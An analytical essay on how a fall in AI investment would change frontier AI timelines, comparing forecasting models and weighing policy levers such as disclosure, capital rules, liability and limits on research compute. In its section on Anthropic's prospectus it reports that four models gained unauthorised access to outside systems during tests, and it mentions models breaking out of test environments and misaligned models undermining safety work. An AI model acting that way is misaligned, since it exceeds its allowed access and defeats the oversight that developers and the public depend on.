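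If the funding slowdown began in the bond market and customers still wanted AI, few chips would sit idle. Companies would build fewer data centres while demand kept rising, so the price of renting chips could go up. If rents fell instead, long contracts would limit who benefits. Anthropic, for example, may have to keep paying the prices it has already agreed while competitors rent for less.

Developers that depend on outside money would have to choose which uses of compute to cut. Suppose a hypothetical developer spends $25 billion a year on compute for serving customers and $25 billion on compute for research and training, and investors supply $15 billion of the total. If the investors leave, the developer will try to protect its revenue by continuing to serve customers. If the whole cut falls on research and training, total compute falls by 30%, but compute for research and training falls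 by 60%. By Greenblatt's formula, in which compute has an exponent of 0.45, research would slow by about a third (0.4^0.45 = 0.66), even if the researchers and their AI tools stayed as productive as before.

Anthropic could put off such a choice for some time. The $117.6 billion it raised from its listing and the accompanying private sale would pay for nearly three years of compute at its third-quarter rate, even without revenue, but it would not last long if spending kept quadrupling every year. OpenAI is more exposed, because its annual revenue of about $50 billion only matches its planned compute spending for 2026, before staff and other costs.

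The profitable hyperscalers would slow less. If they spent only their operating cash flow in 2027, their compute purchases could still grow about 1.6-fold, compared with 2.0-fold with outside finance. Google DeepMind could keep training leading models inside Alphabet, and Amazon or Microsoft might rescue a developer in which they own shares. Progress at the frontier could then continue with fewer competitors, though weaker competition might also reduce spending because the remaining companies would have less need to race.

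A crash could also be evidence about AI's prospects. If investors sold because government bond yields had risen, a forecaster would need to change only their assumptions about compute. If investors sold because customers had found the models less useful than expected, the forecaster should probably lower their estimate of future capability as well.

### Would a bear market turn developers towards products?

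*Finance and AI Timelines*, an essay responding to the *AI 2027* scenario of April 2025, argued that developers would change what they work on if investors lost confidence. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI takes over AI research within about two years, and investors keep paying for it. The essay argued that share prices implied a much more modest future, in which AI would be about as transformative as the search engine.

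The essay used company valuations as evidence of what investors expected from AI. Nvidia was worth $2.5 trillion, although AI that could design chips would make Nvidia's engineers unnecessary, so investors seemed to expect AI to increase demand for chips without learning to design them. OpenAI was worth about $260 billion, Anthropic $61.5 billion and Safe Superintelligence, which had no product, $32 billion. The essay argued that if investors were mainly betting on superintelligence, they would value the three more equally, because their chances of building it were similar. OpenAI's higher value made more sense as a bet that its famous brand would make it the next Alphabet or Meta.

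In a bear market (a long fall in share prices), such investors would demand profits. The essay expected developers to respond within 12 to 18 months by adding advertisements to chatbots or selling customer-service agents. A project to build an AI researcher would bring in no money until it succeeded, so it would be one of the first to suffer.

One reader who commented on the essay doubted that OpenAI's investors could redirect the company, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already prevailed over a hostile board. The same reader thought OpenAI could improve its profits only by cutting research, because it was already doing what it could to raise revenue. The second point supports part of the essay's argument, since cutting research would slow progress whether or not the company also turned to new products.

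Another reader pointed out that Google, already a profitable technology company, had recently reached the front of the race with Gemini 2.5. If venture capital became scarce, frontier research could move inside such companies. The reader also thought the US and Chinese governments would fund the research themselves rather than risk losing the race. That is possible, but approving large sums may take governments longer than a developer can wait.

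Events since then have weakened the essay's case. Anthropic's valuation has caught up with OpenAI's, although OpenAI still has the better-known brand. Investors may now care more about capability, or about Anthropic's faster sales growth. Nvidia's share price was never strong evidence, because a company can earn enormous profits for years before AI replaces its engineers.

The essay also assumed that profitable products need different skills from AI research. Developers now sell coding agents to customers and use the same agents to speed up their own research. A bear market might push developers towards coding agents. The demand for profit would then harm research less than the essay predicted, though the shortage of compute would remain.

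### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has a much more detailed model than Whitfill and colleagues. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the three stages this model simulates. In the first, AI becomes an automated coder that can replace a developer's whole programming staff. In the second, it becomes a superhuman AI researcher, whose research taste (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them) equals the best human's. In the third, AI improves itself without human researchers.

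In the model, training compute directly makes the next AI system more capable, and a shortage of compute for experiments limits how much AI researchers can achieve. Slower investment therefore slows the forecast progress, while automation speeds it up. In most simulations, better software accounts for more than half of the progress.

The model originally used METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs. The forecasters disagreed about what horizon would correspond to an automated coder, and in 2026 they added revenue and coding uplift as measures. Revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The model can allow for slower construction of data centres because it links revenue to capability rather than to the date.

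The forecasters gave the most weight to uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In mid-2026 one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, estimated that uplift was 2, that the amount above 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the amount above 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If a fall in funding slowed capability growth by a third, each doubling would take 7.5 months and the total would be 32 months.

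The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts often. Its first model predicted a superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028, and the December 2025 version moved full automation of coding to 2032. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in compute and staff to slow progress further, before accounting for AI's help with research. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

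METR's assessment of Anthropic led to a larger change in November. The 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues infer from it is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The update compares several methods:

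| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth of uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth of uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

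The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because several of the methods use data from Anthropic or depend on METR's assessment. The first four extend recent trends and have no separate input for funding, so a crash would not change their results until it had already slowed progress. The last method can allow for slower compute growth, but it relies on unusual simulations. Even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. A result that surprising suggests the model is wrong somewhere, and keeping only the few simulations that matched does not fix the error. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge this and discuss possible causes without reaching a firm conclusion. When they also required the simulations to show a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, the predicted date moved later.

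The two models disagree mainly about whether AI labour can make up for missing chips, and the answer determines how much a funding crash matters. If AI Futures is right about 2027, most of the chips needed are already in use or on order, and a crash would probably come too late to prevent a superhuman AI researcher. If Whitfill and colleagues are closer to right, the timing of the later milestones will depend largely on how fast compute grows in 2028 and 2029.

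### Which signs would appear first

The lags in the table are rough estimates. They combine the building and installation times given earlier with another three to nine months for a developer to train, test and release a model.

| Indicator | Lag before capability changes | Forecast it would change |
|---|---|---|
| Construction starts and grid connections | 2.5–3 years | Compute, and therefore capability, from 2029 |
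| Interest rates on new AI bonds, failed share sales | 6 months for weak borrowers, up to 3 years for new sites | How far growth falls towards what companies' own cash can pay for |
| Hyperscalers' capex plans | 6–18 months | Growth of the world's compute |
| Chip and memory orders | 5–15 months | The same, with less time to react |
| Developers' revenue | 3–12 months | How much compute they can afford without investors |
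| Chip rental prices | 3–9 months | Whether a crash leaves idle chips for researchers |
| Share of compute that goes to research | 3–9 months | The pace of algorithmic progress |
| Uplift in controlled trials | A few months | The strength of the self-improvement loop |
| AI's results on judgement tasks | A few months | The date of a superhuman AI researcher |
| Slope of the ECI or time horizon | None | All of them, as a check |

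Rental prices for compute help interpret the other signs. If hyperscalers cut their plans while rents rise, money is probably short and demand is still strong, so a forecaster should expect slower growth in compute. If they cut their plans and rents fall, demand may have weakened, but developers with cash could run more experiments for a while.

Uplift is useful as a warning only if researchers measure it regularly with the same method. METR's trial offers such a method because it uses a fixed research task, which new participants can attempt with each new model. A steady 1.8-fold gain from one generation to the next would support the shorter forecasts, particularly if it also appeared on tasks without a clear score.

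Capability scores respond last and are noisy. If growth in the ECI slowed from 14 points a year to seven, the best model would be only 3.5 points below the old trend after six months, and one unusually good release could hide the change. By then, a fall in chip orders would have been visible for 11 to 21 months.

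## Where governments, lenders and shareholders could act

Governments, lenders and shareholders can deliberately slow AI development or influence how developers use the money they raise. They can give investors more information, make capital more expensive, attach conditions to it, or limit research itself.

### What companies must tell investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first publish a prospectus, which describes its business and the risks of investing in it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can hold up a sale until the company has disclosed enough, but it does not judge whether the business is good for society. Investors can sue if the prospectus misled them about something important.

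Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages concern risks, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic told investors that Claude does a growing part of its research, including safety research. A misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, could undermine that work or affect how Anthropic trains later models. Anthropic also warned that capabilities may improve faster than safety measures, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). It disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests.

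Mills calls Anthropic's risk warnings the wildest in the history of stock-market listings, while Mowshowitz thinks they play down the danger. Both views are reasonable. Few companies warn investors about human extinction, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10–25%, which is starker than a list of risks.

The sale went ahead despite the warnings. The SEC cleared it on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026), and the shares rose on their first day of trading (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). This is only weak evidence that disclosure has no effect, because Anthropic had discussed these risks publicly for years and investors had probably already taken them into account.

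In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) argues that AI companies need a second prospectus about risks to the public. It would be more useful with figures than with general warnings. A developer could report how it divides its compute between capability and safety research, or how often its models have broken out of test environments. General warnings mainly protect the company, because they make it harder for investors to claim they weren't told about a risk. A developer can avoid most prospectus rules by staying private and raising money only from large professional investors.

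The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, can demand information from private companies too. It opened an investigation in the summer of 2026 and later subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on the day the company's prospectus appeared, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

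Consumer-protection law prohibits companies from deceiving customers or treating them unfairly, so a developer can reduce its exposure by promising less. In a 2021 settlement, the FTC made the photo-app company Everalbum delete algorithms it had built with users' photos. A similar order could take a leading model off the market, but the FTC has no general power to limit how fast developers build new ones.

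### Raising the cost of capital

Bank supervisors require banks to fund part of each loan with their shareholders' money, or capital, so that shareholders absorb losses before depositors do. Suppose a bank must hold $1 billion of capital against a $10 billion loan to a data-centre builder, and its supervisor doubles the requirement to $2 billion. If capital costs the bank eight percentage points a year more than deposits, the change costs it $80 million a year, or 0.8% of the loan. If banks lent half the construction cost of a one-gigawatt site and passed on the whole increase, the site's total yearly cost of $8.5 billion would rise by less than 2%.

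Limits on the amount of lending would have more effect. International rules already stop large banks from lending more than 25% of their core capital to one group of connected borrowers. Supervisors could count a hyperscaler and every special-purpose vehicle that depends on its leases as one group, so banks would reach the limit sooner. Insurance regulators could require life insurers to hold more capital against data-centre debt.

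By November 2026 the Federal Reserve had measured banks' exposure to AI and the Bank of England had warned about it. Because both have a duty to protect the financial system, they could justify stricter rules much more easily by possible losses on AI loans than by the dangers of AI itself.

Borrowers can also turn to lenders the rules don't cover. In 2013 American regulators discouraged banks from making risky loans to heavily indebted companies. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York later found that other lenders took over much of the business, partly with money they borrowed from banks. Private credit funds could likewise take over lending for data centres, and Alphabet or Microsoft could sell more bonds.

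Legislatures can raise the cost of data centres through taxes. A 2025 American law lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment from their taxable profits at once. At the 21% federal tax rate, this saves them $2.1 billion on $10 billion of servers. Under the ordinary five-year schedule, the deductions would be worth about $1.84 billion today, assuming an 8% discount rate. Ending the concession would raise the cost of servers by about 2.6%, an increase that ordinary improvement in chips would offset in just over three weeks. Many American states also exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. Ending an exemption from a 6% sales tax would cost builders more, but they could move to a state that kept its exemption.

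These calculations suggest that modest taxes and capital charges would do little to slow AI progress. To slow it much, a measure would have to cut off a large amount of money, as a loss of confidence would.

### Conditions on loans

A lender could require a developer to have outside experts test each model before release, or to use a minimum share of its compute for safety research. If the developer broke the condition, the lender could raise the interest rate or demand early repayment. Lenders have more reason than shareholders to want caution, because they earn the same interest however much the developer gains by moving fast. But they care about their own losses, and a loan due in five years gives them little reason to worry about later dangers.

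Lenders and suppliers already have a great deal of power over Anthropic's finances. According to Mills, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that missing certain obligations could trigger defaults on other agreements, force it to repay debts early and endanger its access to computers. A minor breach of a strict safety condition in a loan could set off the same chain of defaults, so lenders might hesitate to enforce the condition. A higher interest rate would be a more believable penalty.

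Some lenders also profit from faster development, as Broadcom does when Anthropic spends its loan on Broadcom's chips. A developer that disliked a lender's terms could sell shares instead. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus. With the money it has raised since, it could pay for about 20 months of compute without any revenue, even if its spending kept quadrupling every year.

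### Shareholder votes

Outside shareholders can't force Anthropic to slow down or to cut safety work. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects most of the board. Anthropic's business partners mostly hold shares without votes. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that Anthropic does not intend to slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

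Shareholders could sue instead. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. In Delaware, where Anthropic is registered, someone who owns at least $2 million of a listed company's shares can sue to enforce this duty. But judges give directors wide freedom in how they balance these interests.

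Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, and Alphabet's founders hold about half of its votes. Ordinary investors have more influence at companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Apple. In February 2024 the AFL-CIO, an American trade union federation, asked Apple's shareholders to support a report on the company's use of AI and its ethical guidelines. The proposal failed, although it won more than a third of the vote. It concerned disclosure rather than the pace of development, and such votes are usually advisory.

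State officials had more success at OpenAI, because it needed their consent to a new corporate structure. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, could have cut a planned $40 billion funding round to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025. In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, let the restructuring go ahead after OpenAI accepted several conditions, including that its safety committee could stop the release of a model. Officials have this leverage only when a developer needs their permission, and a company with an ordinary structure might never need it.

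### Liability and insurance

Courts and legislatures decide who pays when AI causes harm. If developers had to pay for all of it, they would have a financial reason to be careful. If they also had to buy liability insurance, insurers could charge risky developers more or refuse to cover them.

This works poorly for the largest disasters. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion a year, more than Anthropic's annual revenue. But the owners of a developer worth $1.5 trillion can lose at most that amount, so their expected loss is only $15 billion a year. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

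Governments could model a rule for AI on American nuclear law, which requires reactor operators to buy private insurance and share the cost of larger accidents, up to a legal limit of roughly $16 billion. This would give AI developers a reason to watch each other, since all of them would pay for a large accident at any one company. Developers could try to escape the rule by putting risky work into a subsidiary with few assets or making customers accept the liability.

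### Limits on research compute

A government could limit the share of compute that developers use to make models more capable. Developers could still use their chips to serve customers, so the rule would cost them less revenue than a ban on new data centres. Larsen and Dean's estimate of a one-year delay, described earlier, assumes such a limit.

Existing laws use compute to decide which models need more oversight. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and a 2025 California law uses a threshold of 10²⁶. Developers are allowed to exceed both thresholds if they meet the duties. Each threshold applies to training a single model, so a developer could run millions of small experiments without reaching it.

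A limit on research would be harder to enforce than one on chips, because the same computers serve customers and run experiments. Inspectors could count the chips and check records of what ran on them, but a developer might record an experiment as work for customers or rent computers in another country. Coding agents make research even harder to identify, because an agent helping a researcher looks much like one helping a customer.

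### Which measures suit which cause

If outside finance sets the pace of AI progress, more expensive capital should slow it. Without outside finance, hyperscalers would end 2027 with about 11% less compute, based on the earlier estimates of their purchases and existing chips. That would slow research by about 5% under Greenblatt's formula, although developers that depend on investors' money could slow much more.

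If AI's help to researchers determines the pace of progress, most of the acceleration would continue despite such a loss of funding. A limit on research compute could still have a large effect, as Tadepalli's argument about research chips implies. The table shows how much research slows if a developer loses half its research compute, using Whitfill and Wu's production function with labour and compute equally important at the start.

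| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Without AI help | With a tenfold AI uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 27% | 11% |
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 48% |

A limit on research compute loses more than half its force as AI researchers improve, if they can easily make up for missing chips. If they can't, the limit becomes more powerful, because the developer has plenty of ideas and too few computers to test them. A government that doesn't know which is true would therefore do better to limit research compute than to rely on expensive capital alone.

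### A model of the race between developers

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three developers who compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. The model covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer's compute doubles every six months. It spends 5% on safety research, chooses a share for capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Capability grows according to

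pace = research productivity × √(research compute)

Productivity rises tenfold over the period because AI helps more. Safety researchers also learn more as time passes, so slower development makes each new model less dangerous. But it also exposes people to the models already in use for longer. If developers devote half their compute to capability research, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan takes these two figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project.

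Each developer counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, because the other two would suffer from a catastrophe as well. Arriving early also improves its chance of winning the prize. With N developers, each accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the total hazard by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here r is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), κ is the advantage from each month's lead (7.5%), and π is the prize's share of the industry's value (one half). For three developers, the formula gives about 8.3%. If a common rule sets the same research share for every developer, none can get ahead, and together they gain from any delay that reduces the hazard by more than 0.25%.

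| Situation | Compute for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four developers race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If one of the three acts alone and cuts its research to 0.06%, the others cut theirs only to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57%. Gan also examines the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, but the accord includes no penalties or limits on speed. In the model, such audits can make development safer but do not slow the race.

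The numbers are illustrative. Gan chose κ so that racing developers would spend half their compute on research, so the model isn't independent evidence that competition makes them do so. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, which is a much smaller benefit.

Gan assumes a fixed growth rate for compute, so investors play no part. Solving the same equations with other growth rates gives a rough idea of how finance would change the results:

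| Growth of compute | Half goes to capability research | 15% goes to capability research |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every six months | 18 months | 25 months |
| Doubles every year | 22 months | 34 months |
| Stops | 32 months | 58 months |

Limiting research to 15% of chips adds only seven months if compute keeps doubling every six months, because after about ten months 15% of the chips provide as much research compute as half of them did at the start. The limit adds 26 months if compute has stopped growing. A fall in investment and a limit on research would therefore strengthen each other's effects.

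More expensive capital could also backfire. In the model, a higher discount rate makes developers more impatient. If the rate doubles, the reduction in hazard that they demand rises from 8.3% to 9.0% a month, which pushes them to spend more of their compute on research. But a crash that cut the number of developers from three to two would slow the race, unless the survivors bought the failed developer's computers.

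### A model of an agreement between countries

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long two rival countries could keep an agreement to pause AI capability research. In the paper's scenario, one country starts six months behind the other, and both continue safety research while their stocks of chips grow. If the follower secretly resumed capability research at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. If it waited a year, it would need 8.6 months, and if it waited two years, 5.7, because it would have more chips. As the pause went on, the leader would therefore have less time to discover the cheating and respond.

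Gan gives each country's outcomes invented values: 2.5 for cooperating, 3.2 for cheating successfully and 1.0 for an open race. Inspectors discover cheating at a rate of m per month, and w is the number of months in which a response would still help. Cheating doesn't pay if

m × w ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] = 0.383

Inspections cost each country 27 × m. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept an m above 1.5 / 27, or 0.056. The agreement can therefore last only while w is at least 0.383 / 0.056, or 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below this after 18.9 months.

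| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never |

A fall in investment in both countries would slow the growth of compute and let the agreement last longer, while a building boom would shorten it. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, which would need much cheaper inspections or much slower growth of compute than the example assumes.

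The result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. When Gan replaces the invented risks with those of the 75% scenario, the agreement can hold only between about months six and ten. With those of the 25% scenario, it fails almost at once because avoiding a race is worth less. The model also treats investment as fixed, although companies might build fewer data centres if they couldn't use them to train better models.

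### Objections to slowing AI through finance

Profitable companies could keep developing AI without outside money. A commenter on *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, an essay about how a crash would affect AI safety, expects survivors such as Google to hire researchers and take over nearly finished data-centre sites from failed developers. Governments could also pay for development. Even so, the survivors would probably grow more slowly than the whole industry does now, and a regulator would have fewer companies to watch.

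Government funding would not necessarily make AI development more cautious, because a state that pays for AI could demand fewer limits than private investors do. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow every lawful use of its models, including domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and in October the two were still in court over this.

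Rivals abroad are a more serious problem. In Gan's model, a leader that cut its research to 0.06% of compute would lose its lead after about 14 months. It could keep the lead by using at least 0.85%, but the chance of a global catastrophe would still be 72%, mostly because of the follower. However, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress by learning from the leader, so a slower leader would leave it less to copy. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, and the real share could be much lower. Financial measures in one country are therefore safest when they are mild enough to preserve its lead, or when the rival slows down too.

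A crash could also cut safety research before capability research. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* predicts that many funders would move on and talented young people would lose interest, but also that there would be more time before very powerful AI arrives. In Gan's race model, making safety research a quarter less productive raises the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 89%, partly because developers respond by racing harder. Governments and charities could protect safety research by funding it several years in advance, so that it would not depend on developers' profits.

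If a crash left chips idle and cheap to rent, advanced AI could spread to more people, because developers with no safety staff could afford experiments that only the leading developers can run today. Governments could require chip owners to check who rents large numbers of chips. The problem would shrink as the chips became outdated, but several years of cheap computing might be enough for many groups to catch up with today's models.

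### Would a crash make regulation easier?

Some people might welcome a crash for its political effects, even if it did little to slow the technology. Angry investors would want someone to blame, and AI companies would have less money for lobbying. Crashes have led to new laws before. The United States created the SEC in 1934, after the crash of 1929, and passed stricter accounting rules in 2002, after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom.

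Those laws mostly protected investors. After an AI crash, legislators could tighten the rules on guarantees and circular financing without addressing dangerous models. Warnings about powerful AI might also become less persuasive. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* predicts that people will dismiss them as hype that companies used to raise money. Governments trying to save jobs might be reluctant to put new burdens on a struggling industry.

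The political effect of the crash would depend heavily on its cause. If customers had found the models disappointing, voters would see little need to restrain them. If an AI system had caused a serious accident, demands for safety rules would be much stronger. A crash that began in the bond market would provide little evidence about the technology, so its political effect is hard to predict.

A slump might still be a good time to agree on limits to research compute. Developers with falling budgets would lose little by accepting a limit above what they currently use, and it would start to restrict them when investment recovered. They would then also have good reason to seek its repeal, so the law would need to stay in force through the next boom.
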